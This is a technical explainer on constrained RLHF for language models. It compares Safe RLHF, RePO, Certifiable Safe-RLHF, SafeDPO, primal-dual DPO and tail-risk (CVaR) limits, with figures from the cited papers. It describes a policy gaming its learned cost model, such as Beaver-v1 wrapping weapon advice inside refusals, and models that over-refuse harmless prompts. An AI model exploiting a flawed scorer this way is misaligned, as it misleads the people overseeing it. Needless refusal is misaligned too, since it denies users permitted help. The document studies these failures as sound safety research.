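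Both ingredients are hard to get. An annotator who sees only the text can't tell who is asking, whether they will act on the answer, or whether they could have found it elsewhere. Setting the values of $D$ requires judging ratios, such as how many insults are as bad as one death. The grades of minor, moderate and severe that Ji and colleagues collected for their version of Safe RLHF are a real improvement, but they have to be converted to numbers before they can be averaged. A constraint that scores the grades 1, 2 and 3 would allow policies that it would reject if the scores were 1, 100 and 10,000. A roboticist also has to choose how much more weight to give injuries than scuffs, but can then observe which of the two occurred.

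### Where the zero comes from

Rankings alone leave the zero point open. For the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model behind the pairwise term, one extra condition settles it in the general case: *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero. With language models the gap is wider, since every comparison is between responses to one prompt. Any amount $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt can be added to the scores,

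$$C'(y,x)=C(y,x)+b(x)$$

and the predicted rankings stay exactly the same. Here are two versions of the scores for four responses:

| Prompt | Response | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I bake bread? | A correct recipe | −4 | −1 |
| How do I bake bread? | The recipe with a jibe at the reader | −2 | 1 |
| How do I poison someone? | Vague hints | 3 | −1 |
| How do I poison someone? | Usable instructions | 5 | 1 |

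Both versions predict that 88% of annotators would call the second answer to each prompt worse. But in version B, a jibe at a baker gets the same harm score as usable instructions for a poisoning. The average score of the four responses is 0.5 in version A and 0 in version B, so they exceed a limit of 0 only in version A.

The pairwise term doesn't train the network to get these offsets right. The offsets aren't random, though, because the same parameters score every prompt and similar prompts tend to get similar offsets. In the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty on large scores. Without the classification term, this penalty would pull each prompt's scores towards an average of zero, as in version B.

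The classification term supplies the missing information. Dai and colleagues measured its contribution with an ablation (a test with one component removed), training a cost model on the first round's rankings alone. That model ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels. Just over half the responses in that round's comparisons were harmful, so on a similar test set someone who always guessed "harmful" would have done almost as well. Adding the classification term raised ranking accuracy to 74.47% and agreement with the safety labels to 95.62%.

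Two later methods drop the term anyway. One is HC-RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, which introduces it, argues that the term artificially raises the costs of harmful responses and lowers those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF therefore trains its cost model on rankings alone, which don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale. Yet the paper still treats zero as the line between safe and harmful, and its statistical guarantee applies to the average of these scores.

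The other method is RAD, from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. They also train the cost model with the standard pairwise objective. For their Safe RLHF baseline they set the limit at −10, on the grounds that the reference policy's average cost was about 0. This is easier to defend, because the offsets cancel when two policies answer the same prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[C_\pi+b(x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[C_{\text{ref}}+b(x)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[C_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{ref}}]$$

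"Ten points better than the reference policy on average" therefore has a definite meaning even without a true zero, but it does not establish how harmful the reference policy was. The offsets do not cancel when researchers count the responses that score below zero, as Chittepu and colleagues do to measure safety. They also do not cancel in RAD's own constraint, which compares quantiles of costs pooled over all prompts.

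Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require both responses to come from the same prompt. The paper shows that comparisons across prompts improve annotation quality if the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve, because the responses differ more on average. For harm scores, comparing the jibe at the baker with the poisoning instructions would also link the two prompts' offsets. One overall constant would remain undetermined, but a modest number of safety labels could determine it.

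### How often the score is wrong

With both terms in the loss, Dai and colleagues report these accuracies on test data:

| Cost model | Ranks a pair correctly | Classifies a response correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified, from all three rounds | 70.44% | 85.83% |

The researchers used the unified model to compare language models from different rounds. Classification got worse in round two, when the researchers began writing attack prompts. The language model's remaining failures were presumably also less blatant by then. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on only 66.53% of safety judgements, so there may not be much room to improve the ranking figures, even though they look low.

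An accuracy of 85.83% is useful when half the responses are harmful, but much less useful on a model like Beaver-v3, which gave harmful answers 2.45% of the time. If the cost model errs equally often on safe and harmful responses, then out of 10,000 responses it would catch 210 of the 245 harmful ones and also flag 1,382 safe ones. Only about 13% of the flagged responses would be harmful, and the average cost would depend mostly on how the cost model scores safe text.

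*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result from an independent test of Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 test items from the Safe RLHF data. The model caught all 534 harmful responses but also classed 422 of the 466 safe ones as harmful. Its overall accuracy was 57.8%, which is hard to reconcile with 85.83%. A misplaced zero point would produce such a pattern, since adding a constant to every score can push safe responses over the threshold without changing the ranking. Such a shift might come from a different version of the cost model or differently formatted text, but this is a guess.

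Pandit and colleagues blame the loss function itself. In their example, one safe response scores −0.9, and annotators consistently rank a second safe response as slightly more harmful. Five responses produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels, and the loss is lowest when the second response scores about 0.1, on the harmful side.

The example doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, in which every comparison brings both responses' labels with it. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels, the best score for the second response satisfies

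$$\sigma(C_2)=\sigma(C_1-C_2),\qquad\text{so}\qquad C_2=\frac{C_1}{2}=-0.45$$

and adding more comparisons doesn't change this. Comparisons with safer responses can pull a safe response towards zero, but they can't pull it across if the network is able to fit each score separately. A real network can't quite do that, so some safe responses may still end up above zero, but the number of comparisons is not the reason.

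### Sensitivity to keywords

Their other explanation is that the score depends more on alarming words than on what a response means. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The answer is that it can't be done without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. Human labellers considered this answer safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model gave it 0.80, on the harmful side. The model gave 0.70 to a refusal to help someone extract government data, apparently because the refusal described social engineering as dangerous and unethical.

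Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. They collected answers from a language model trained with Safe RLHF and asked whether each was acceptable, meaning a proper answer to a harmless prompt or a refusal of a harmful one:

| Judge | Acceptable answers to 250 harmless prompts | Acceptable refusals of 200 harmful prompts |
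|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 221 | 179 |
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 18 | 14 |
| Pandit and colleagues' cost model | 225 | 187 |

Safe RLHF's cost model clearly rejects far too many responses. It is less clear whether keywords are the cause, because the model also rejected 91% of the safe responses in the ordinary test data. A cleaner experiment would replace the alarming words in a response with neutral ones, keep the meaning, and measure how much the score changed.

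The replacement is a classifier built on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already tuned for safe conversation. It learned from 2,500 prompts and responses with binary labels, including harmless ones with sensitive terms, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1. The labellers marked any information that could assist misuse as harmful, whatever purpose the user gave. On XSTest, the classifier was slightly more lenient than the experts and accepted at least eight refusals that they did not. A version trained on Safe RLHF's own training data gave a more convincing result. It classified 97% of the same 1,000 test items correctly, although it missed eight harmful responses and the old model missed none.

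Better harm scores also made the language model safer. Pandit and colleagues kept Safe RLHF's training method and changed only the cost model. On their own prompts, the share of responses that people judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%. On JailbreakBench, a public set of prompts designed to get around safety training, it rose from 57.0% to 71.0%, and the gain was similar when WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, judged the responses. When Pandit and colleagues also replaced the training penalty, people judged more than 90% of responses safe on both sets of prompts.

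Dai and colleagues had found that training against a plain classifier's output improved harmlessness much less than training against their cost model. The two experiments used different data and different starting networks, so Pandit and colleagues' success may come more from careful labels and a network already tuned for safety than from the absence of rankings. As they acknowledge, their classifier also doesn't measure severity, so an obvious insult and obvious instructions for a poison both score close to 1.

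### Training against a fixed score

Test accuracy describes the cost model's errors on ordinary responses, but training searches for unusual ones. Suppose that a policy could answer a prompt in 100 ways, all with a true cost of 1, and that the cost model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the 100 errors will typically be about −5, so one answer scores around −4 and looks comfortably safe, although it is as harmful as the other 99. Reinforcement learning makes that answer more likely, and the average error across all 100 doesn't reveal the problem because it is close to zero.

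The constraint can't detect when the policy drifts towards answers whose harm the cost model underrates, because the multiplier $\lambda$ responds to the same scores. As the policy drifts, the measured average falls and so does $\lambda$, which weakens the pressure to avoid harm even though the true harm hasn't changed. A robot can exploit a flaw in its simulator in much the same way, but its engineers find out when the real machine hits something. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a fresh set of human labels.

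One comparison in Pandit and colleagues is consistent with this kind of exploitation. In the ordinary test data, Safe RLHF's cost model classified 44 responses as safe, and all 44 were labeled safe in the dataset. Among 1,000 responses from a language model trained with Safe RLHF, it classified 94 as safe, but a human expert judged 8 of those harmful. The numbers are small, and the expert may have been stricter than the original crowdworkers, so this is weak evidence.

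When asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 began and ended its answer with a refusal, but in between it discussed which weapons would suit which circumstances. Dai and colleagues regard such answers as an intermediate stage toward a model that is both more helpful and more harmless. Training would also produce such answers if the words of a refusal lowered the learned cost by more than the advice raised it.

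Each round of Safe RLHF uses fresh labels and a new cost model. These can correct an error once the policy has begun to exploit it, but only if the new sample contains responses that exploit the error and the crowdworkers recognise the harm. The cleaning advice that 40% of annotators consider safe would still get a low score in the next round.

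## Average limits compared with per-response limits

Even if new labels made the cost model score every response correctly, with zero exactly on the line between safe and harmful, the developers would still have to decide what to compare with the threshold. They could use the average cost over everything the language model writes, the average for each prompt, or the cost of each individual response.

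### Safety compensation

With a threshold of zero, the average limit is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[C(y,x)\right]\le 0$$

the per-prompt limit is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[C(y,x)\right]\le 0\quad\text{for every prompt }x$$

and the per-response limit is

$$C(y,x)\le 0\quad\text{for every prompt }x\text{ and every response }y\text{ that the policy can produce}$$

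A policy that meets the per-response limit also meets the per-prompt limit, and a policy that meets the per-prompt limit also meets the average limit. The reverse is not true. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of safety compensation, with two prompts and one response to each. The costs are −10 and +5, so the average is −2.5 and the policy meets the average limit, although the second response is harmful.

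The second prompt in the example violates the per-prompt limit because its average cost is 5. But costs can also cancel out across responses to the same prompt. If a model refuses a request for poison instructions half the time, scoring −10, and complies the other half, scoring +5, the average cost for that prompt is −2.5. A user who asks three times still has a seven-in-eight chance of getting the instructions.

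Peng and colleagues also looked for compensation in training. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, even though nearly half its responses scored above zero, and trained the model on them with five random seeds. Near the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still harmful under the average limit, compared with only a few under their own method, which targets the per-response limit. This is as expected, since the multiplier falls while the average meets the limit. Because they chose the prompts to create the problem, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary training.

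### The case for averaging

Safety compensation is a real flaw in Safe RLHF, but it is a much weaker objection to averages in general. Suppose that the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C]=\Pr(\text{harmful response})$$

and a threshold of 0.001 allows one harmful response in a thousand. A safe response can't cancel a harmful one, because its cost is zero and never negative.

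The average is even more useful when costs are calibrated to damage. The expected total harm from $N$ responses is $N$ times the average cost, and anyone who wants to reduce the harm a chatbot does should care about that total. For example, suppose one model is mildly rude once in a thousand responses, and another gives usable poison instructions once in 100,000. If rudeness has a cost of 1 and the instructions have a cost of 10,000, the average costs are 0.001 and 0.1, so the rude model does a hundredth as much expected harm. A per-response limit can't be used to rank the two models because both violate it.

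A damage-based average can also include the harm that refusals do, such as refusing to tell somebody how much paracetamol is safe to take. Under a strict limit on the text of responses, that refusal can get a perfect score.

Large volumes also help, because they make the total number of harms more predictable. A service that gives 100 million responses a day and insults the user in one response per million would produce an average of 100 insults a day, usually between 80 and 120 if they occur independently. The yearly total would be about 36,500, give or take 1%. An organisation can set a budget for a total this predictable. The argument is weaker for rarer harms. At one incident per ten billion responses, the same service would average between three and four incidents a year, and anything from none to eight would be unsurprising.

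There is also a moral objection that good medical advice to a thousand people does not make up for helping to poison one person. But avoiding all risk to individuals would mean not releasing the model, so the objection is mostly about how much weight to give severe harms and whether benefits to some people should offset harm to others. Designers can choose an answer to both questions when they define a damage-based cost.

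Safe RLHF's score has none of these properties. It mostly reflects how sure annotators would be that a response is safe, so high confidence that some responses are safe can offset harmful responses in the average.

The average limit also has a technical advantage. The duality result that justifies using a multiplier requires that some policy have an average cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that such a conservative policy is not hard to obtain in practice, and Du and colleagues suggest a model that refuses harmful questions as an example. Under standard conditions, there is then no duality gap, meaning that with the right weight on cost, the penalised problem has the same best value as the constrained one.

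A developer can also lower the threshold to add a margin, which makes it harder, but still possible, for a low-cost response to offset a harmful one. At Safe RLHF's later threshold of −3, the policy with costs of −10 and +5 fails, but one with costs of −12 and +5 passes because its average is −3.5.

### Counting only the positive part

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones. It replaces each cost with its positive part, $\max(C,0)$, so −10 and −0.1 both become 0 while +5 stays at 5. In their two-prompt example, the new average is 2.5, so the policy fails the constraint.

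The strict limit can then take the form of an average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C(y,x),0)\right]\le 0$$

If a cost is zero for safe responses and positive for unsafe ones, its average is zero exactly when every response the policy can sample is safe. The per-response limit is therefore an expected-cost constraint with a different cost function and a threshold of zero. Most of the dispute about averages is about what to count as a cost and how much of it to allow.

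In Safety Gym, the cost of a step is 0 or 1, so a robot cannot bring its cost below zero by staying further from a vase. When the threshold is 25, a run with no cost can still offset one that exceeds the threshold, but when the threshold is zero, no run can offset another. Safe RLHF kept the expectation from robotics but used a cost that can be negative, so responses with negative costs can offset harmful ones even at a threshold of zero.

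A small positive threshold gives something in between. If $\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)]\le\epsilon$, then Markov's inequality, which fails for Safe RLHF's original costs, gives

$$\Pr(C\ge a)\le\frac{\epsilon}{a}\qquad\text{for any }a>0$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, at most 0.2% of responses can have a cost of 5 or more. The bound is useless for responses with costs just above zero, since a policy could produce a great many of them and still keep its average cost within the limit.

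RePO's training loop resembles Safe RLHF's until the reward and cost models have scored a batch. RePO then classes responses with a cost above zero as harmful and the rest as safe. It trains on the safe responses using only the helpfulness reward, and on the harmful ones using the same weighted combination of reward and cost as Safe RLHF. This sorting is necessary because PPO evaluates each response relative to an expected value, and a response can be less harmful than expected but still harmful.

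The weight on cost follows a different rule too:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\min\bigl(\lambda+\alpha\,\overline{\max(C,0)},\ \lambda_{\max}\bigr)$$

where the bar denotes the average over the batch. On a batch with costs of −10 and +5, Safe RLHF with a threshold of zero would lower its multiplier. RePO, at the step size of 0.1 that Peng and colleagues used for Alpaca-7B, would raise the weight by 0.25. The weight never falls, so training does not relax once the average looks good.

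### Why no finite weight enforces the strict limit

The average of the positive part of the cost can't be below zero, so no policy can meet the strict limit with any margin, and Slater's condition fails. Peng and colleagues say that strong duality is then very likely to fail, and give this as a main reason for replacing the ordinary multiplier.

Losing the condition doesn't prove that there is a gap, but it causes trouble even when there isn't one. Take a prompt with two possible answers, a safe one with a reward of 1 and a harmful one with a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. Suppose that the reference model gives each of them half the time, and set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 1 to keep the numbers simple. The best policy for a fixed weight $\lambda$ gives the harmful answer with odds of

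$$e^{(3-2\lambda)-1}=e^{2-2\lambda}$$

| Weight on cost | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.0000015% |

At a weight of 10, the probability is small enough for most purposes. But it reaches zero only as the weight goes to infinity, so training cannot find a correct finite multiplier.

An ordinary language model can't satisfy the per-response limit literally, because it gives every string some probability. The average of the positive parts therefore stays above zero however long training continues. RePO's weight would keep rising, so Peng and colleagues cap it, at 15 for Alpaca-7B.

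The cap on $\lambda$ brings back a trade-off. Ignoring the KL penalty, a harmful response with cost $c$ still beats a safe one if its reward is higher by more than $\lambda_{\max}c$. On Alpaca-7B, rewards were also multiplied by 0.1, which makes the required lead ten times larger. A response with a cost of 2 would need a lead of 300 points, which is unattainable in practice, but one with a cost of 0.01 would need only 1.5. The trade-off therefore matters mainly for responses with costs just above zero. That would be fine if the cost depended on severity, but a dangerous answer that only half of annotators recognise as dangerous also has a cost near zero.

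Guarantees are still possible when strong duality fails. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning Without Strong Duality*, Ma et al. (2025) consider problems where the environment may differ from the learner's model of it, and prove that their rectified method converges to a nearly optimal policy that meets the limit. Their experiment used a grid world, which is tiny compared with the space of possible responses to a prompt.

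### RePO against Safe RLHF

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the method introduced in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*. SACPO trains a model for helpfulness and then for safety, under an average limit. Peng and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and from Llama3.2-3B, a smaller Meta model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

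| Starting model | Training | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Average cost | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 43.99% | 23.74% | 6.24 | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | −12.50 | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.72% | 59.50% | −8.32 | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | −13.85 | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 41.59% | 21.98% | 7.51 | – |
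| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | −6.92 | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 53.73% | 24.95% | 4.12 | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% | −12.43 | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF rows show how low-cost responses can compensate for high-cost ones. On Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was almost 7 points below zero, although nearly a quarter of the responses scored above zero. Anyone who checked only the average would have concluded that the model met its limit comfortably.

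RePO had the highest safe rate in every comparison in the table, without a loss in average reward. The reward scores come from the same reward model that RePO was trained against, so they probably overstate its performance slightly. GPT-4o also preferred RePO's answers to Alpaca-7B's in 67.64% of cases and Alpaca-7B's in only 7.95%, but it was instructed to prioritise harmlessness, so this result is weak evidence about helpfulness.

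The two judges' ratings differ less than the table suggests, because they mostly cover different prompts. The cost model scored answers to the Safe RLHF test prompts. On a sample of 100 of these, GPT-4o rated 94% of the answers from RePO's Alpaca-7B safe, close to the cost model's 96%. GPT-4o's overall figure is lower because it also covers four other sets. The hardest set includes requests such as one for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. On that set, GPT-4o rated only 49% of RePO's answers safe, against 22% for Safe RLHF. A per-response limit in training evidently did not ensure safe responses to less familiar kinds of prompts. On 40 prompts about controversial topics, SACPO did better than RePO, at 80.5% against 67.5%.

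Peng and colleagues describe the comparison with Safe RLHF as an ablation, on the grounds that the main difference between the algorithms is the positive part. For Alpaca-7B, the comparison does not isolate that difference. The baseline was the released Beaver-v1, which Dai and colleagues had trained in their first round with their own prompts and settings, including a KL coefficient of 0.1, compared with 0.05 for RePO. For Llama3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues trained the baseline themselves, but at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, compared with $7.5\times10^{-6}$ for RePO. Both algorithms made one pass through the data, so the baseline may have had less opportunity to change. RePO's settings also multiply the reward by 0.05, which makes cost matter more relative to helpfulness. The settings listed for Safe RLHF include no such factor.

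The positive part probably helps, since the experiment on prompts with a passing average also suggests that it does, and that result has a clear mechanism. It is unclear how much of the 5.5-point or 15-point difference in the cost model's safe rate comes from the positive part. A better test would train both methods with the same learning rate and reward scale, and compare them at several values of each.

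### A fixed penalty that still allows compensation

Certifiable Safe-RLHF, the method that Pandit and colleagues built around their replacement cost model, also has a rectified penalty. The name suggests something like RePO, but the order of operations is different. RePO takes the positive part of each cost and then averages. Pandit and colleagues average first:

$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta)-\lambda\max\bigl(J_C(\theta),0\bigr)$$

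Here $J_C$ is the average cost minus the limit, and $\lambda$ is fixed. For two responses with costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, RePO's penalty term is 2.5, while the penalty based on $J_C$ is 0 because the −10 offsets the +5. The paper that uses $J_C$ acknowledges this and argues that enforcing the limit on every sample would make training brittle because the worst violation would dominate it.

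Their cost model also reduces the problem by giving scores between 0 and 1, so a very safe response can't get a large negative score. But under an average limit of 0.5, the threshold they use to class a single response as safe, half the responses could score 1 if the other half scored 0.

The "certifiable" part is a theorem about the best solution of the penalised problem. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$, that solution earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the limit, and exceeds the limit on average cost by at most

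$$\epsilon=\frac{R_{\max}}{\lambda}$$

The proof assumes that the best policy's average reward is not negative. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the bound doubles. Even under the smaller bound, keeping the excess below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 requires a weight as large as 200 when rewards go up to 10. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight and rely on experiments to show that it is enough.

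In those experiments, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to get around safety training, remained unsafe when the weight varied between 3 and 10. A fixed weight of 30 made every response safe according to the cost model, but many responses then had low helpfulness scores, including some that had already been safe and useful.

Their human evaluation separates the effect of the penalty from that of the cost model. With Safe RLHF's cost model, replacing the adjustable multiplier with the fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses from 64.0% to 70.3%. With their own cost model, the same change raised it from 75.3% to 93.6%, and the share that people judged both safe and helpful rose from 65.6% to 90.3%. This comparison is cleaner than RePO's because it changes one component at a time. But both objectives limit an average, so the gain can't come from stricter treatment of individual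 responses. It more likely comes from the penalty's weight staying high until the average meets the limit, whereas Safe RLHF's multiplier drifts. The penalty was also much more effective with the better cost model, which suggests that putting more weight on an inaccurate cost score achieves little.

### Strict and average limits without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It gives each response an implied score,

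$$s(y,x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

which is high when the policy has made the response more likely than the reference model did. Training then adjusts the policy until these scores predict which response people prefer. Researchers have adapted DPO to both kinds of limit.

The best policy under the per-response limit is the reference model with every harmful response removed and the others reweighted by their reward. This works if the reference model has at least one safe response to each prompt. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original safety objective and derives an equivalent one that training can optimise directly. The method enforces the limit by editing the preference data. As *BSO* (2026) explains, if people preferred a harmful response to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the pair so that the safe response wins. It discards pairs in which both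 responses are harmful.

SafeDPO needs only labels of safe or harmful, so safe responses can't offset harmful ones in an average, and there is no threshold to tune. But it treats all harmful responses alike, and it discards pairs in which both responses are harmful, which can lose a lot of data. Such pairs made up 44% of the comparisons in the first round of Safe RLHF, and they presumably include many of the prompts that the starting model handled worst.

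The method also adds a margin $\Delta$, which requires the safe response to beat the harmful one by more than ordinary DPO would. *BSO* describes the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. In their conference slides on SafeDPO, Kim and colleagues report safety of about 100% and acknowledge that this strictness comes "at the cost of conservativeness".

Du and colleagues' method, primal-dual DPO, keeps the average limit. It first trains one model on helpfulness preferences alone, whose implied score $s_{\text{help}}$ stands in for the reward. At the best policy for a multiplier $\lambda$, the policy's own implied score equals $R-\lambda C$, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Rearranging gives

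$$C(y,x)=\frac{s_{\text{help}}(y,x)-s(y,x)}{\lambda}+\text{a term for the prompt}$$

A response counts as harmful to the extent that the new model gives it a lower probability than the helpfulness model did. Training fits these costs to the harmlessness rankings, where the prompt's term cancels out. The procedure trains two models, one fewer than Safe RLHF.

The full algorithm sets the multiplier by collecting several human judgments of whether each sampled response is safe, converting them to log-odds, and averaging the log-odds. Most of the experiments instead fixed the multiplier $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the threshold had no effect on training. Du and colleagues also prove that the violation of the limit shrinks with more data and more rounds of training, but the result applies to a model drawn at random from all the rounds. It therefore bounds an average over models, prompts and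 responses, and one of those models could be well over the limit.

On the Safe RLHF test prompts, primal-dual DPO got better average reward and cost scores than SafeDPO and worse ones than Beaver-v3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it did best. However, average cost is an awkward way to compare it with SafeDPO. A response with a cost of −2 already meets SafeDPO's per-response limit of zero, so lowering its cost to −12 improves only the average. The share of responses with a cost above zero would be a fairer measure.

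### Refusals

The most serious practical objection to per-response limits is that the cost model makes mistakes. Under an average limit, a good answer wrongly scored at +1 can survive because other scores offset it, though harmful answers can survive the same way. Under a per-response limit, every false alarm counts as a violation, and training pushes the model towards answers the cost model scores as safe, which are often refusals.

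Safe RLHF's cost model would be very poorly suited to enforcing a per-response limit. In Pandit and colleagues' test on XSTest, people found 221 answers to harmless prompts acceptable, but the cost model rejected at least 203 of them, all of which a strict limit would have blocked. Random errors would do less damage, since the language model could often rephrase an answer until it passed. But if the cost model rejects every useful answer on a topic, the language model can only refuse, and the cost model sometimes scored even refusals as harmful.

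With a better judge, more pressure need not lead to more refusals. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, people accepted 225 answers from the model trained with Certifiable Safe-RLHF and 221 from the one trained with Safe RLHF. If all the unacceptable answers were refusals, the refusal rates would be 10.0% and 11.6%. On the 200 harmful prompts, the Certifiable Safe-RLHF model gave 191 acceptable refusals and the Safe RLHF model gave 179. But both methods limit an average, so we can infer little from these figures about what a per-response limit would do with the same judge. Peng and colleagues did not test whether RePO refuses harmless prompts, which is the main gap in their evidence that its safety does not reduce helpfulness.

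SafeDPO provides a more direct test. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight base models with several preference methods, including SafeDPO, and tested them on harmful prompts and on XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful. SafeDPO was among the safest methods, but its models refused more harmless prompts and wrote worse answers to ordinary ones.

Plain DPO showed the same pattern without a per-response limit, so strictness can't be the whole explanation. Cherednichenko and Klypa point to likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. Suppose both start at 1%, and training reduces the preferred response to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The preferred response is now five times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss falls, but 1.4 percentage points of probability have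 moved to other text, which may include refusals.

Their method, Suan, keeps the probabilities of both responses closer to those of the reference model. It was nearly as safe as DPO, with fewer refusals and better answers. They tuned Suan's settings but used published defaults for the other methods, which gives Suan some advantage. However, Suan still refused less than DPO and SafeDPO when they varied the strength of regularisation for all three on Llama-3.1.

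Refusals depend on how much of the model's work the limit covers, as well as on the limit itself, the judge and the training method. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of harmless answers, a strict limit on all answers could spoil one in ten. If the limit covers only questions about making poisons, and those are one question in 10,000, the same error rate could spoil one answer in 100,000.

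## Limits on the worst outcomes

A developer who finds a per-response limit too strict can limit the worst part of the cost distribution instead. If the limit covers only the worst 1% of responses, the other 99% have no effect on whether the model passes. Roboticists have used such limits for years, and researchers have recently adapted them to language models.

### What an average leaves open

If costs are never negative and average at most $d$, then by Markov's inequality at most a share $d/t$ of responses can cost $t$ or more. With $d=0.02$, at most one response in 50 can cost 1 or more, and at most one in 10,000 can cost 200 or more. This is the tightest bound possible without further information, because a policy whose responses cost $t$ with probability $d/t$ and nothing otherwise reaches it. A limit on the average therefore allows harms to be more severe as long as they are proportionally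 rarer. The inequality doesn't apply to signed costs like Safe RLHF's.

A developer who cares only about total expected damage can accept the trade between severity and frequency, but one who wants to be more cautious about disasters than their expected damage justifies has to limit something other than expected cost.

### Measuring the tail

Sort a model's responses from the lowest cost to the highest. The quantile function $Q(q)$ gives the cost at position $q$ in this order, so at most 1% of responses cost more than $Q(0.99)$. The value at risk, or VaR, for a tail fraction $\alpha$ is $Q(1-\alpha)$, the cost at the edge of the tail. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost inside the tail. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, define it in a way that also works when many outcomes have the same cost:

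$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}Q(u)\,du$$

Suppose 2% of model A's responses have a cost of 1, 0.01% of model B's responses have a cost of 200, and all their other responses have a cost of 0. Both models have an average cost of 0.02 per response.

| Tail | VaR of A | VaR of B | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
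| Worst 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Worst 0.005% | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

At the worst 1%, VaR favours B because B's disasters lie beyond the edge of the tail, where VaR ignores them. CVaR includes them and favours A. At the worst 5%, CVaR can't tell the models apart. Both tails now contain all of the model's harmful responses, plus harmless ones that cost nothing, so

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}$$

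For these models, limithe average cost of the worst 5% of responses to 0.4 is the same as limiting the overall average to 0.02. When safe responses have zero cost and the tail fraction is larger than the harm rate, the tail average is just the overall average divided by the tail fraction. If a harm occurs once in a million responses, a tail limit differs from a limit on the average only when the tail fraction is below one in a million. Estimating such a small tail takes far more responses than a training batch contains.

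CVaR is more useful when costs can be negative, because it gives the guarantee that a limit on the average doesn't:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Pr(C>d)\le\alpha$$

If more than a fraction $\alpha$ of responses have a cost above $d$, then all of the worst fraction $\alpha$ (the tail) do, so their average cost is also above $d$. A developer who wants at most 1% of responses to have a cost above zero can therefore require the average cost of the worst 1% to be at most zero. Safety compensation can still happen inside the tail: if 0.5% of responses cost 5 and the next-worst 0.5% cost −5, the model passes because the average is zero.

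Spectral risk measures generalise the idea by giving every quantile a weight:

$$\rho_w(C)=\int_0^1 w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq$$

The weights are never negative, never decrease as costs get worse, and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and a weight of $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction $\alpha$ with nothing elsewhere gives CVaR. Smoother choices are possible, such as

$$w(q)=\frac{3e^{3q}}{e^3-1}$$

This gives the worst response about 20 times the weight of the best, but only 3.2 times the weight it has in an ordinary average. For the two models above, the measure is 0.061 for A and 0.063 for B, so it barely distinguishes them.

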